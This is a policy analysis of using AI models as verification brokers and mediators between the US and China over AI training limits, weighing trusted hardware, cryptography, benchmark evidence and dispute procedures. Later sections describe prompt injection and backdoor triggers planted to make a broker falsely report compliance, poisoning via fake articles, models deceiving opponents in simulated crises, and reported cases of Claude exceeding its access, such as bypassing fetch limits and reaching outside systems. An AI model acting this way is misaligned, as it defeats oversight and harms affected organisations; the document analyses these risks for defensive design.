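| 60% | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.475 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

With human inspectors, one side or the other always has a reason to break the agreement. At 60% the leading state would cheat, and at 80% the trailing state would use what it had learned to race. With the broker, both states would stay within the limit at 80% or above.

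In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing except whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. They suggest that states could give a third party full access on condition that it reported only whether they were complying. But they note that a state might refuse because the third party might cover up cheating by the side it favours, or because the other side's spies might infiltrate it, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

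### One question and three possible answers

The Soviet Union and the United States solved a small version of this problem in the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans wanted to check what left a Soviet missile factory, but it also made missiles the treaty allowed. They devised a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of the allowed ones.

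An AI model might be able to work out from a data centre's logs what the chips were doing, which no simple sensor can do. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model as an intermediary between parties who do not trust each other. In one of its examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores personal data insecurely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a model and its instructions. The model then examines the code and the database, and can answer only "yes" or "no".

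A broker for a training limit could follow the same procedure.

1. The governments agree on a question and define its terms. They might ask whether any training run in the past month used more than 100 units of computing.
2. They choose a model that both have examined, fix its instructions and restrict its output to "yes", "no" or "unclear".
3. The inspected government loads its logs and code onto hardware that both sides trust. The hardware produces a signed digital fingerprint of the model and of the records, so that both governments can later confirm what it processed.
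4. The model reads the records, and both governments receive its answer at the same moment.
5. The operators erase the machine's memory.

Shumailov and colleagues describe an extreme version of the hardware. The parties would X-ray the machine and compare it with its blueprints, enclose it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut its power after each use so that it retained no data.

Much of the protection for secrets comes from limiting the broker to three possible answers. Each answer carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so three years of monthly answers could carry at most about 57 bits, or about seven characters of text. Even a broker rigged to send coded messages could not leak a model through these answers, although it could leak a short password.

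The governments would also have to fix the question in advance. If the inspecting side could keep changing the limit it asked about, ten yes-or-no questions would reveal the size of the rival's largest training run to within about a thousandth of the possible range. The check would then measure the rival's capability as well as its compliance, which can make a close race more dangerous.

In a small test, Shumailov and colleagues also showed Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, a thousand random networks of points. Each network came with a proposed colouring in three colours, and the model had to say whether any two linked points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised just 14% of the valid colourings. Current models are far more capable, but it is still useful to know that the model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the checking. A broker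 could likewise leave calculations to ordinary software and use the model for judgements, such as whether a job that the owner had labelled "customer service" was really training.

### Cryptography, sealed hardware and human inspectors

Cryptographers can answer some compliance questions without an intermediary. In multi-party computation, several parties jointly calculate a result without showing each other their data. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Both rely on mathematics, so neither government has to trust a model's judgement. They suit exact questions, such as whether a list of sealed numbers adds up to less than a limit.

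Cryptographic methods are much less practical for reading code and logs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites one that takes about five minutes to produce each token, or fragment of a word, with a fairly small language model. At that rate, a 100-word answer would take about eleven hours.

Duddu and He built the first working version of the idea proposed by Shumailov and colleagues. They used trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that encrypt what they hold and can produce a signed statement of what they ran. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centres. The models answered questions about private documents, found what several private lists had in common and searched a private database.

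Even with the hardware sealed, the models still gave away secrets in their answers. In the document test, hostile questions made two of the three models reveal protected details every time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary. After that, hostile or indirect questions extracted protected details in at most 5% of cases on average. Accuracy fell only slightly in most tests. An answer took two or three seconds, the check about nine more, and a rewrite another 29. The signed statements added less than 0.2% to the running time.

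A 5% leak rate would still be too high for state secrets. A rival that could ask 20 questions, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing a secret, would have a 64% chance of learning at least one. But Duddu and He's models wrote free text, and a broker limited to one word could leak far less.

Whoever operates the machine may also learn something by watching which records the software opens. Duddu and He prevent this by making the software scan the whole database for every question, but they consider that impractical for more than about 100,000 records, and a large data centre's logs could easily exceed that. The inspected government could run the machine itself, since it already knows its own records, but it would then have plenty of time to tamper with the hardware unobserved.

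Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chips' manufacturers and leave out attacks that infer secrets from clues such as a chip's power use. Beijing would find it hard to trust Intel and Nvidia, which are American companies. If the governments ran each check twice, once on American and once on Chinese hardware, a difference between the answers would expose some kinds of tampering. But the records would then be on two machines, and a flaw in either could leak them.

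Human inspectors need no new technology and can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. An inspector who came to check a training log might see that the building had more cooling than its declared chips needed. But nobody can erase an inspector's memory at the end of a visit.

### What exists and what does not

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes the broker in a long list of verification methods. The paper calls this approach "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", in which an AI system works on secret data and releases only a harmless result. Two countries could, for example, jointly design an "Evaluations Bot" to test each other's models. The table gives the paper's estimates of how long it would take to design and introduce the broker and the methods that might support or replace it.

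| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who review code | 1–2 years |
| An AI system that reads secret data and reports only a result | 1–4 years |
| Trusted execution environments | 1–4 years |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run to confirm it | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof devices that monitor or restrict AI chips | 2–5 years |
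| A data centre that both sides trust with their secrets | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in most of these figures. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they count the time from when governments commit to the work. They estimate the number of people needed instead of the money. Most of the technical items would take fewer than 200 experts about a year of research, but putting many of them into practice would take thousands of people.

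Rival governments could probably have a capable AI model well before they had a place to run it that both trusted. Nvidia's chips can already run code in a sealed mode, but Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design that mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a government would have both the chips and the money to attempt them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups verification methods into six layers. Three depend on hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer should eventually be able to detect violations on its own. If three layers each caught half of all violations and their failures were unrelated, together they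 would catch 87.5%.

In the hardware layers, a broker would analyse what the chips, taps and sensors recorded. The layers that depend on people could give some assurance with little preparation. But Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the hardware layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, including how to prove that a group of chips ran only the job its owner declared.

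As of 2026, Duddu and He's prototype is the closest thing to a test of the broker. It shows that a model can process confidential text quickly on commercial hardware with few leaks. But the test texts were public material such as Wikipedia summaries, and nobody had falsified them to mislead the model. No one appears to have run the test that matters most for an agreement between states, which is to try a broker on a data centre's logs after the owner has tried to disguise a forbidden training run.

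### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing is breaking a training limit. The broker catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no violation. For simplicity, it never answers "unclear". In 1,000 situations like this one, Beijing would be cheating in 200 and complying in 800.

| | Beijing is cheating | Beijing is complying | Chance that Beijing is cheating, given the report |
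|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Clean report | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

An alarm therefore raises Washington's suspicion from 20% to 82%, and a clean report lowers it to 2.6%. About 18% of alarms would be false, even though the broker detects 90% of violations, because most governments in this example comply and a small fraction of them trigger alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, since a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply.

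Washington might also worry that someone had rigged the broker to report "clean" whatever it found. If the chance of that is 10%, whether or not Beijing is cheating, a clean report still lowers Washington's suspicion from 20% to 4.7%. That is nearly twice as high as it would be without the risk of rigging.

Honest and cheating governments are unlikely to rig the broker at the same rate, because a government that means to cheat has the most reason to do so. Suppose half of all cheats rig it and no honest government does. The overall chance of rigging is still 10%, but after a clean report the chance that the other government is cheating is now 12.6%. If every cheat used a site the broker never saw, Washington would learn nothing from the report.

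| | Suspicion after an alarm | Suspicion after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the broker is sound | 82% | 2.6% |
| A 10% chance of rigging, whether or not Beijing is cheating | 82% | 4.7% |
| Half of all cheats rig the broker, and no honest government does | 69% | 12.6% |
| Every cheat uses a hidden site | 20% | 20% |

The broker's accuracy in laboratory tests could therefore matter less than what the inspected government can do beforehand. In the third row, catching 99% of violations instead of 90% would reduce suspicion after a clean report only from 12.6% to 11.7%.

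### Hidden sites, doctored records and a compromised model

A broker can examine only the records it receives, so the governments would need another way to find undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, but millions of chips were already in use in 2024 with no central register. Large sites are easier to spot because 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly the output of a naval reactor. To avoid detection, a government could spread a training run over many small sites, which is becoming easier as methods for linking distant chips improve.

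The second weakness is that a digital fingerprint proves which records the broker read but not whether they are true. If only the inspected government vouches for them, the broker lacks the independent information a mediator needs to expose a bluff. Inspectors could test the records by repeating parts of a declared training run in a trusted data centre and comparing the results. If a tenth of the segments were false, checking 30 at random would find at least one false segment 96% of the time.

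An AI broker could also compare the chip-hours available at a site with the chip-hours its owner can account for. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner can prove how 6.8 million of them were used, the broker can check whether the remaining 400,000 would be enough for a forbidden run.

Owners could distort these sums. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that officially needed 100 units of computing might use 150. If the broker accepted this explanation for the extra 50 units without testing it, an owner could divert a third of its computing to something else. An owner could also present one long training run as several short ones. Requiring every run to start from random values that inspectors can reproduce would make this harder.

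The agreement needs to specify what happens when the broker answers "unclear". Suppose the broker gives that answer 5% of the time when a government is complying, and every cheating government deliberately muddles its records to get it. An "unclear" answer would then raise the probability that a government is cheating from 20% to 83%, slightly more than an alarm does. If the answer had no consequences, muddling records would be the easiest way to cheat.

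The model could also fail without being tampered with. An owner might hide text in its code telling the model to answer "no". Because both sides must examine the model, the inspected government would have its own copy and could try thousands of such tricks in private until one worked. Shumailov and colleagues raise this problem with open models generally. The governments could reduce the danger by approving several models and choosing one at random after the inspected side had submitted its records. To work reliably, a trick would then have to fool all of them, although models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses.

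One side might instead plant a hidden behaviour in the model before the other examined it. A phrase in the logs could then trigger a false report of compliance, and even a careful examination might not find the hidden behaviour. The governments could use a model from a third country, but they would then have to trust its developer.

### Who would settle a disputed alarm?

If the broker reports a violation and the accused government denies it, the accuser has no evidence to show its allies and the accused has nothing specific to refute, because the operators have erased everything the broker based its finding on. The broker cannot settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about whether it is reliable.

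The digital fingerprints would allow a second check. The accused government would keep its original records, and it could not replace them undetected because the replacements would not match the fingerprints. If it refused to produce its records, or produced ones that did not match, the agreement could treat that as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for states that refuse to cooperate with verification.

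A different model could then examine the same records, along with evidence from another source, such as power measurements. If this second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, another alarm would raise the estimated chance of a violation from 82% to 99%. A clean result would lower it to 32%, still above the initial 20%, which would probably satisfy neither side. Running the original model again would add little, because it would probably repeat any mistake it had made.

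The next step would be for a small team of inspectors from both countries, and perhaps a third country, to read the disputed records at a secure site and report only their conclusion. They would learn some secrets, but they would see only a small part of the records, and only once. Routine human inspections would reveal far more.

If the inspectors also disagreed, the decision would fall to the two governments. Nobody could enforce an arbitrator's ruling on a great power, so a joint commission is more realistic. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their first agreements on nuclear arms, and it could not overrule either government. The agreement should therefore specify what each side may do if the commission deadlocks. For example, it could allow the accuser to resume its own training runs.

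Disputes would be common if every alarm started one. With monthly reports and a 5% rate of false alarms, a government that always complied would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If an accusation required two independent alarms, that chance would fall to 3%. The chance of catching a real violation would also fall, from 90% to 81%, barely above the 80% needed to keep the leading state honest in the earlier example.

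The parties would also have to keep the broker up to date, because new chips and training methods would change what the logs looked like. If every update needed both governments' approval, a government that had found a way to fool the old version could refuse to approve a new one. The agreement could prevent this by making each version expire on a fixed date and barring large training runs after that date until both governments had approved a replacement.

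Speed matters as much as accuracy, because a secret run that began just after one monthly report could continue for a month before the next, and a six-week dispute would extend that to about ten weeks. The agreement could require the accused government to switch off the disputed chips during the dispute, which inspectors could confirm with cameras or by measuring the site's power use. If a single alarm triggered a six-week shutdown, a complying government would lose an average of 3.6 weeks of computing a year at the affected site to false alarms. If two alarms were required, it would lose little more than a day a year.

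## Would rival governments accept an AI mediator?

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said publicly whether it would let an AI system mediate between them. In two recent consultations, professional mediators saw many uses for AI but favoured keeping it under a human mediator. Researchers have also tested how AI models advise governments in crises and arms control, and some of the results would give both governments reason to hesitate.

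### What mediators would use AI for

*AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts, which CSIS held with the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar. Mediators are under the most pressure from conflicts with many actors and from scattered information, and their teams are often small and short of secure analytical help. Atalan and colleagues see a role for AI in summarising information, translating, exploring scenarios and monitoring agreements after the parties sign. They recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios.

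Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), which reports on a consultation that included round tables in Britain and at Stanford University, gives more concrete examples. In Cyprus, 60 years of negotiations have left so many records that people disagree about what the two sides once accepted, and a database open to both could settle such arguments. In Yemen, local radio stations are among the main sources of news about ceasefire violations. An AI system could search their broadcasts for repeated reports from one place and direct satellites to it. In Ukraine, cameras and observers sometimes recorded one incident as several violations, and software could merge the duplicates.

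Washington and Beijing have large staffs and only each other to deal with, so they need less help of this kind than an overworked envoy in Yemen, but they could still use some. A shared tool that compared English and Chinese drafts before publication would probably have caught the small differences between the official texts they published after the September summit, and either government could have checked the tool's work in minutes.

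### Why they want a person in charge

Workshop participants worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation when adopting AI. If a summary turned "we could discuss a cap" into "we accept a cap", the delegation might never speak freely to the mediator again. A person who had been in the room might catch the mistake. Atalan and colleagues therefore want AI to support work that the mediator controls, and people to remain responsible for political judgement and building trust.

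Dialogue Action adds that enemies build a relationship partly by explaining themselves to each other. Software that turned both positions directly into a draft would save time but skip that exchange. It could also rush leaders into terms they cannot defend at home.

Human mediators sometimes withhold part of the truth to keep talks moving, and Dialogue Action suggests that people may find this less acceptable in an AI system. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, the mediator prevents wars only because it sometimes conceals that one side is weak. Governments that insisted on a fully transparent AI mediator would remove its main advantage over direct talks.

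The consultations provide limited evidence about Beijing, because Dialogue Action's list of participating institutions includes the US State Department, the British and German foreign ministries, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese institutions. Professional mediators also have an interest in concluding that human mediators should stay in charge. The field has few agreed rules so far. Dialogue Action found no ethical framework for using AI in peacebuilding, and practitioners were still discussing a possible code of conduct at a Geneva workshop co-hosted by CMI, a peace organisation (CMI, 2025).

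### Advice that changes with the country

Most large language models come from American companies and were trained mainly on English-language, Western sources. Dialogue Action predicts that parties to a conflict may argue over which AI to use. It also describes a possible future in which data is split into two pools, one for the United States and its allies and one for China and its allies.

Researchers have tested models for national leanings by giving them the same situation with different countries in it. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) swapped the countries in 400 expert-written scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models in the study recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia.

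American and Chinese models shared this tendency, so it was not simply a bias towards the developer's country. It is also unclear which side the tendency would help in mediation. A system that encouraged Washington to stand firm and Beijing to compromise might get the Americans better terms, or lead them to walk away from a good deal.

Those models date from 2024. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer models, four American and four Chinese. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times with the options in random order. In crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. The average was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, the lowest of the nine countries.

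The United States received relatively forceful advice in the older test and the least forceful in the newer one. The tests covered different questions, and a government could not safely infer a model's leanings in one from its leanings in the other. Some differences in the advice given to each country may also be reasonable. In a small sample of written explanations, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

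The questions most relevant to an AI agreement were about whether a state should cooperate with limits on nuclear weapons. The table shows the two models that refused most often and the two that refused least.

| Model | Developer's country | Refused to cooperate | Gave the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | China | 72% | 77% of questions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 69% | 86% |
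| GPT-5.2 | United States | 44% | 63% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 41% | 48% |

The developer's nationality was a poor predictor of the models' answers here too. But the models were less opposed to cooperation than their refusals suggest, because they could only choose between cooperating and not cooperating. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, as most diplomats would.

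All the questions were in English, but a mediator may have to work in two languages. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A mediator that spoke English to one delegation and Chinese to the other might therefore advise them differently, even if it favored neither country.

Test results can also go out of date within months. In May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warned that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. In the August paper, which shares authors with that warning, no model recommended using them in even 2% of its answers, and the paper declined to attribute differences between models to where their developers were based. If Washington had rejected Chinese models because of the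 May figure, it would have relied on a result that no longer held in August. CSIS's proposal that the two governments agree on common tests for escalation and national bias holds up better, and they could do this without showing each other any code.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, each model announced an intention and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. The models sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

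This does not mean that the same models would deceive the parties to a negotiation, since a mediator has no war to win. The effect of deadlines is more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Governments that tested a mediator in practice sessions without time pressure might see it behave quite differently the night before a summit.

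### Systems that step outside their instructions

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

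Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the disclosures also prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

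The link-shortening case shows how a mediator could leak a secret without trying to. Suppose it may search the web but must not reveal anything the delegations have told it. Whoever runs a website can see the address a visitor requests, so the mediator would disclose a confidential figure if it requested an address containing it. The obvious precaution is to give the mediator no internet connection and have people bring it documents. It could then do less, particularly in monitoring, but it would have far fewer ways to cause harm.

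Even that precaution can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's evaluation partner had designed the exercises as simulations without internet access, and Claude was told this in its instructions, but a configuration error gave Claude access to the internet.

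Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

These models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a mediator would misbehave. They do show that detection can be slow, since a company that could read every transcript took about seven months to notice one of the incidents. In secret talks, far fewer people could read the transcripts, and Beijing would hardly be satisfied if the developer used its own model to check the mediator's conduct.

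### Human control and an interested developer

The United States and China said in 2024 that humans would keep authority over nuclear launches, and after the Shenzhen meeting Bessent described a similar understanding about major military operations. Neither position rules out an AI mediator, since a government can refuse whatever a mediator proposes. In a fast-moving crisis, though, the right to refuse might give officials little control. An official with two minutes to approve a message that an AI system had drafted in Chinese would probably rely on the system's own translation.

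Another difficulty is that any limit on AI would affect the companies that build AI mediators. A cap on training might stop the mediator's developer from building its next model, or hold back a competitor. Even if the developer did nothing improper, a government that disliked the proposed cap could easily cite this conflict of interest as a reason to reject it.

The governments could use the benchmarks' method to test for this. They could give the system the same draft limit many times, changing only which companies the limit would restrict, and see whether the advice changed. The foreign-policy and nuclear benchmarks cover conflicts, alliances and weapons, so they do not show how models would advise governments on restricting AI.

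A mediator that both governments had examined and frozen would also fall behind the newest models. Each delegation could use a stronger system to work out which claims would move the mediator's proposals in its favour. Replacing the mediator would require another joint examination, and a limit on training might delay its successor. The governments could exempt the successor from the limit, but that would create a loophole for a highly capable model.

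### Four ways to set one up

The obstacles affect some designs much more than others. The table compares an AI assistant with three arrangements in which an AI system would deal directly with the parties.

| Design | Who could corrupt it | How they might be caught | What happens when it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to a human mediator | The developer, the mediator's staff, or anyone who plants false material online | The mediator compares its output with what the parties said | The mediator corrects the error, or takes the blame for passing it on |
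| One open-weight model that both sides examine | The developer, or a government that practises tricks on its own copy | Both governments run the same tests and compare results | Both receive the same bad proposal, and both must approve a repair |
| Two models, each trusted by one side | The government or developer behind each model | The models give different accounts of the same talks | Talks stall over the difference, unless both models make the same error |
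| A system hosted by a third state or international body | The host, its suppliers, or spies among its staff | Outside auditors inspect it, if the host lets them | The host can suspend it, but may hide the error from the parties |

People who use an AI assistant might stop checking its work. Dialogue Action warns that mediators could lose skills they no longer practise and turn to the software for ideas before trying to form their own. A party could also mislead the assistant, even without access to it, by filling the internet with fake posts or articles. In talks on AI, a few dozen planted reports about progress in Chinese chipmaking might be enough to change a summary the mediator relied on.

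Washington and Beijing could each test an open-weight model in their own laboratories, because its developer publishes the numbers that determine how it behaves and anyone can run a copy. All four Chinese models in the nuclear benchmark are open-weight, as is Meta's Llama. The two governments might also learn something about each other by agreeing on the tests, and Dialogue Action suggests that rivals could build confidence by designing a tool together. But building a new model together would be harder than examining an existing one, since each side would have to show the other how it trains models and what data it uses.

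Examining a model properly takes many runs, because it can give different answers to the same question. A model that recommends a concession 80% of the time will give different answers in 32% of pairs of runs. A government would need about 80 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this model from one altered to recommend the concession 60% of the time. Such a test takes little compute, but it would not reveal an alteration that took effect only in the real talks.

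This variation also complicates the design with two models. A single disagreement between the American and Chinese systems about what a delegation had offered would not by itself be evidence of tampering. The delegations could compare and discuss both answers, as Dialogue Action proposes, which might be useful even if both were wrong. But using two models cannot correct a leaning that they share, and American and Chinese models leaned the same way in the older foreign-policy benchmark.

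The two-model design might be the easiest of the three for governments to accept, because neither would have to trust the other's software. Without that trust, however, it might also achieve the least, because each government would probably discount the other model's output, as it already discounts the other side's diplomats.

Rival governments may distrust an AI mediator even if a neutral third state hosts it, because Switzerland's neutrality once served as cover for spying. The Washington Post revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. During the Camp David talks in 1978, American intelligence was reading the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they were suspicious of the company's ties to the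 West.

Beijing would be similarly suspicious of a neutral host today, especially one that ran the mediator on American chips. Washington could also pressure such a host by threatening its chip supply. An international body would spread control among more countries, but it would still have to get its models and chips from somewhere, and every interested intelligence service would target its staff.

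A government that did not trust the host could still use the system for work it could check itself. For example, it might let the system keep the official record of the talks, because each delegation could compare that record with its own notes. It would have much less reason to tell the system what limits on computing power it would privately accept.

### What a fair comparison would measure

Human mediators also leak, make mistakes and take sides. Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, sympathised with Britain when he mediated over the Falklands, and the United States was spying on one of the parties while it mediated at Camp David. The Camp David agreement has still lasted for decades, so a mediator does not have to be above suspicion to be useful.

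Dialogue Action acknowledges that people are biased too, but argues that an AI system's bias could do more damage because outsiders can prove it. If researchers showed midway through the talks that the mediator favoured Washington, Beijing could reject everything it had proposed. Before the talks begin, though, being easy to test is an advantage. Testers can put an AI mediator through the same negotiation 80 times and count how often each side comes out ahead, which they can't do with a human envoy.

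Human mediators also use software. The office of the UN envoy for Yemen keeps in touch with negotiators through groups on WhatsApp, which is owned by the American company Meta, according to ICIP's *Peace in the digital age*. A fair comparison of human and AI mediators would therefore include the human mediator's phones, translators and analysts.

Suppose a mediator has a staff of ten, and each has a 1% chance of leaking something important during the talks. The chance of at least one leak is about 9.6%. If an AI assistant replaced four of them, the total risk would fall only if the assistant's chance of leaking was below about 3.9%. A leak from the assistant could also be larger, because an intruder who copied its files might get every confidential conversation at once, while an interpreter can reveal only what they remember.

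Claims that AI models are too ready to escalate also need a comparison with humans. The nuclear benchmark has none, partly because experts disagree so much that the researchers would have needed answers from a wide range of them. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That war game would be worth repeating with current models, and with the models acting as mediators instead of advising one side.

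A good trial would randomly assign simulated disputes to direct talks, professional mediators with their usual staff, the same kind of team with an AI assistant, or an AI mediator. Direct talks are the most important comparison for the United States and China, which have no mediator now. Researchers could repeat each dispute with the two sides' roles reversed to see whether the mediator favoured one country. They could also give each mediator a different harmless secret and see which secrets leaked to the other side.

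Researchers would need about 300 trial negotiations without a leak to be 95% confident that a mediator leaks in fewer than 1% of negotiations. An AI mediator could get through 300 simulated negotiations in a few days, whereas human professionals might need years. But the simulations would not include determined attempts by Chinese or American intelligence services to break in.
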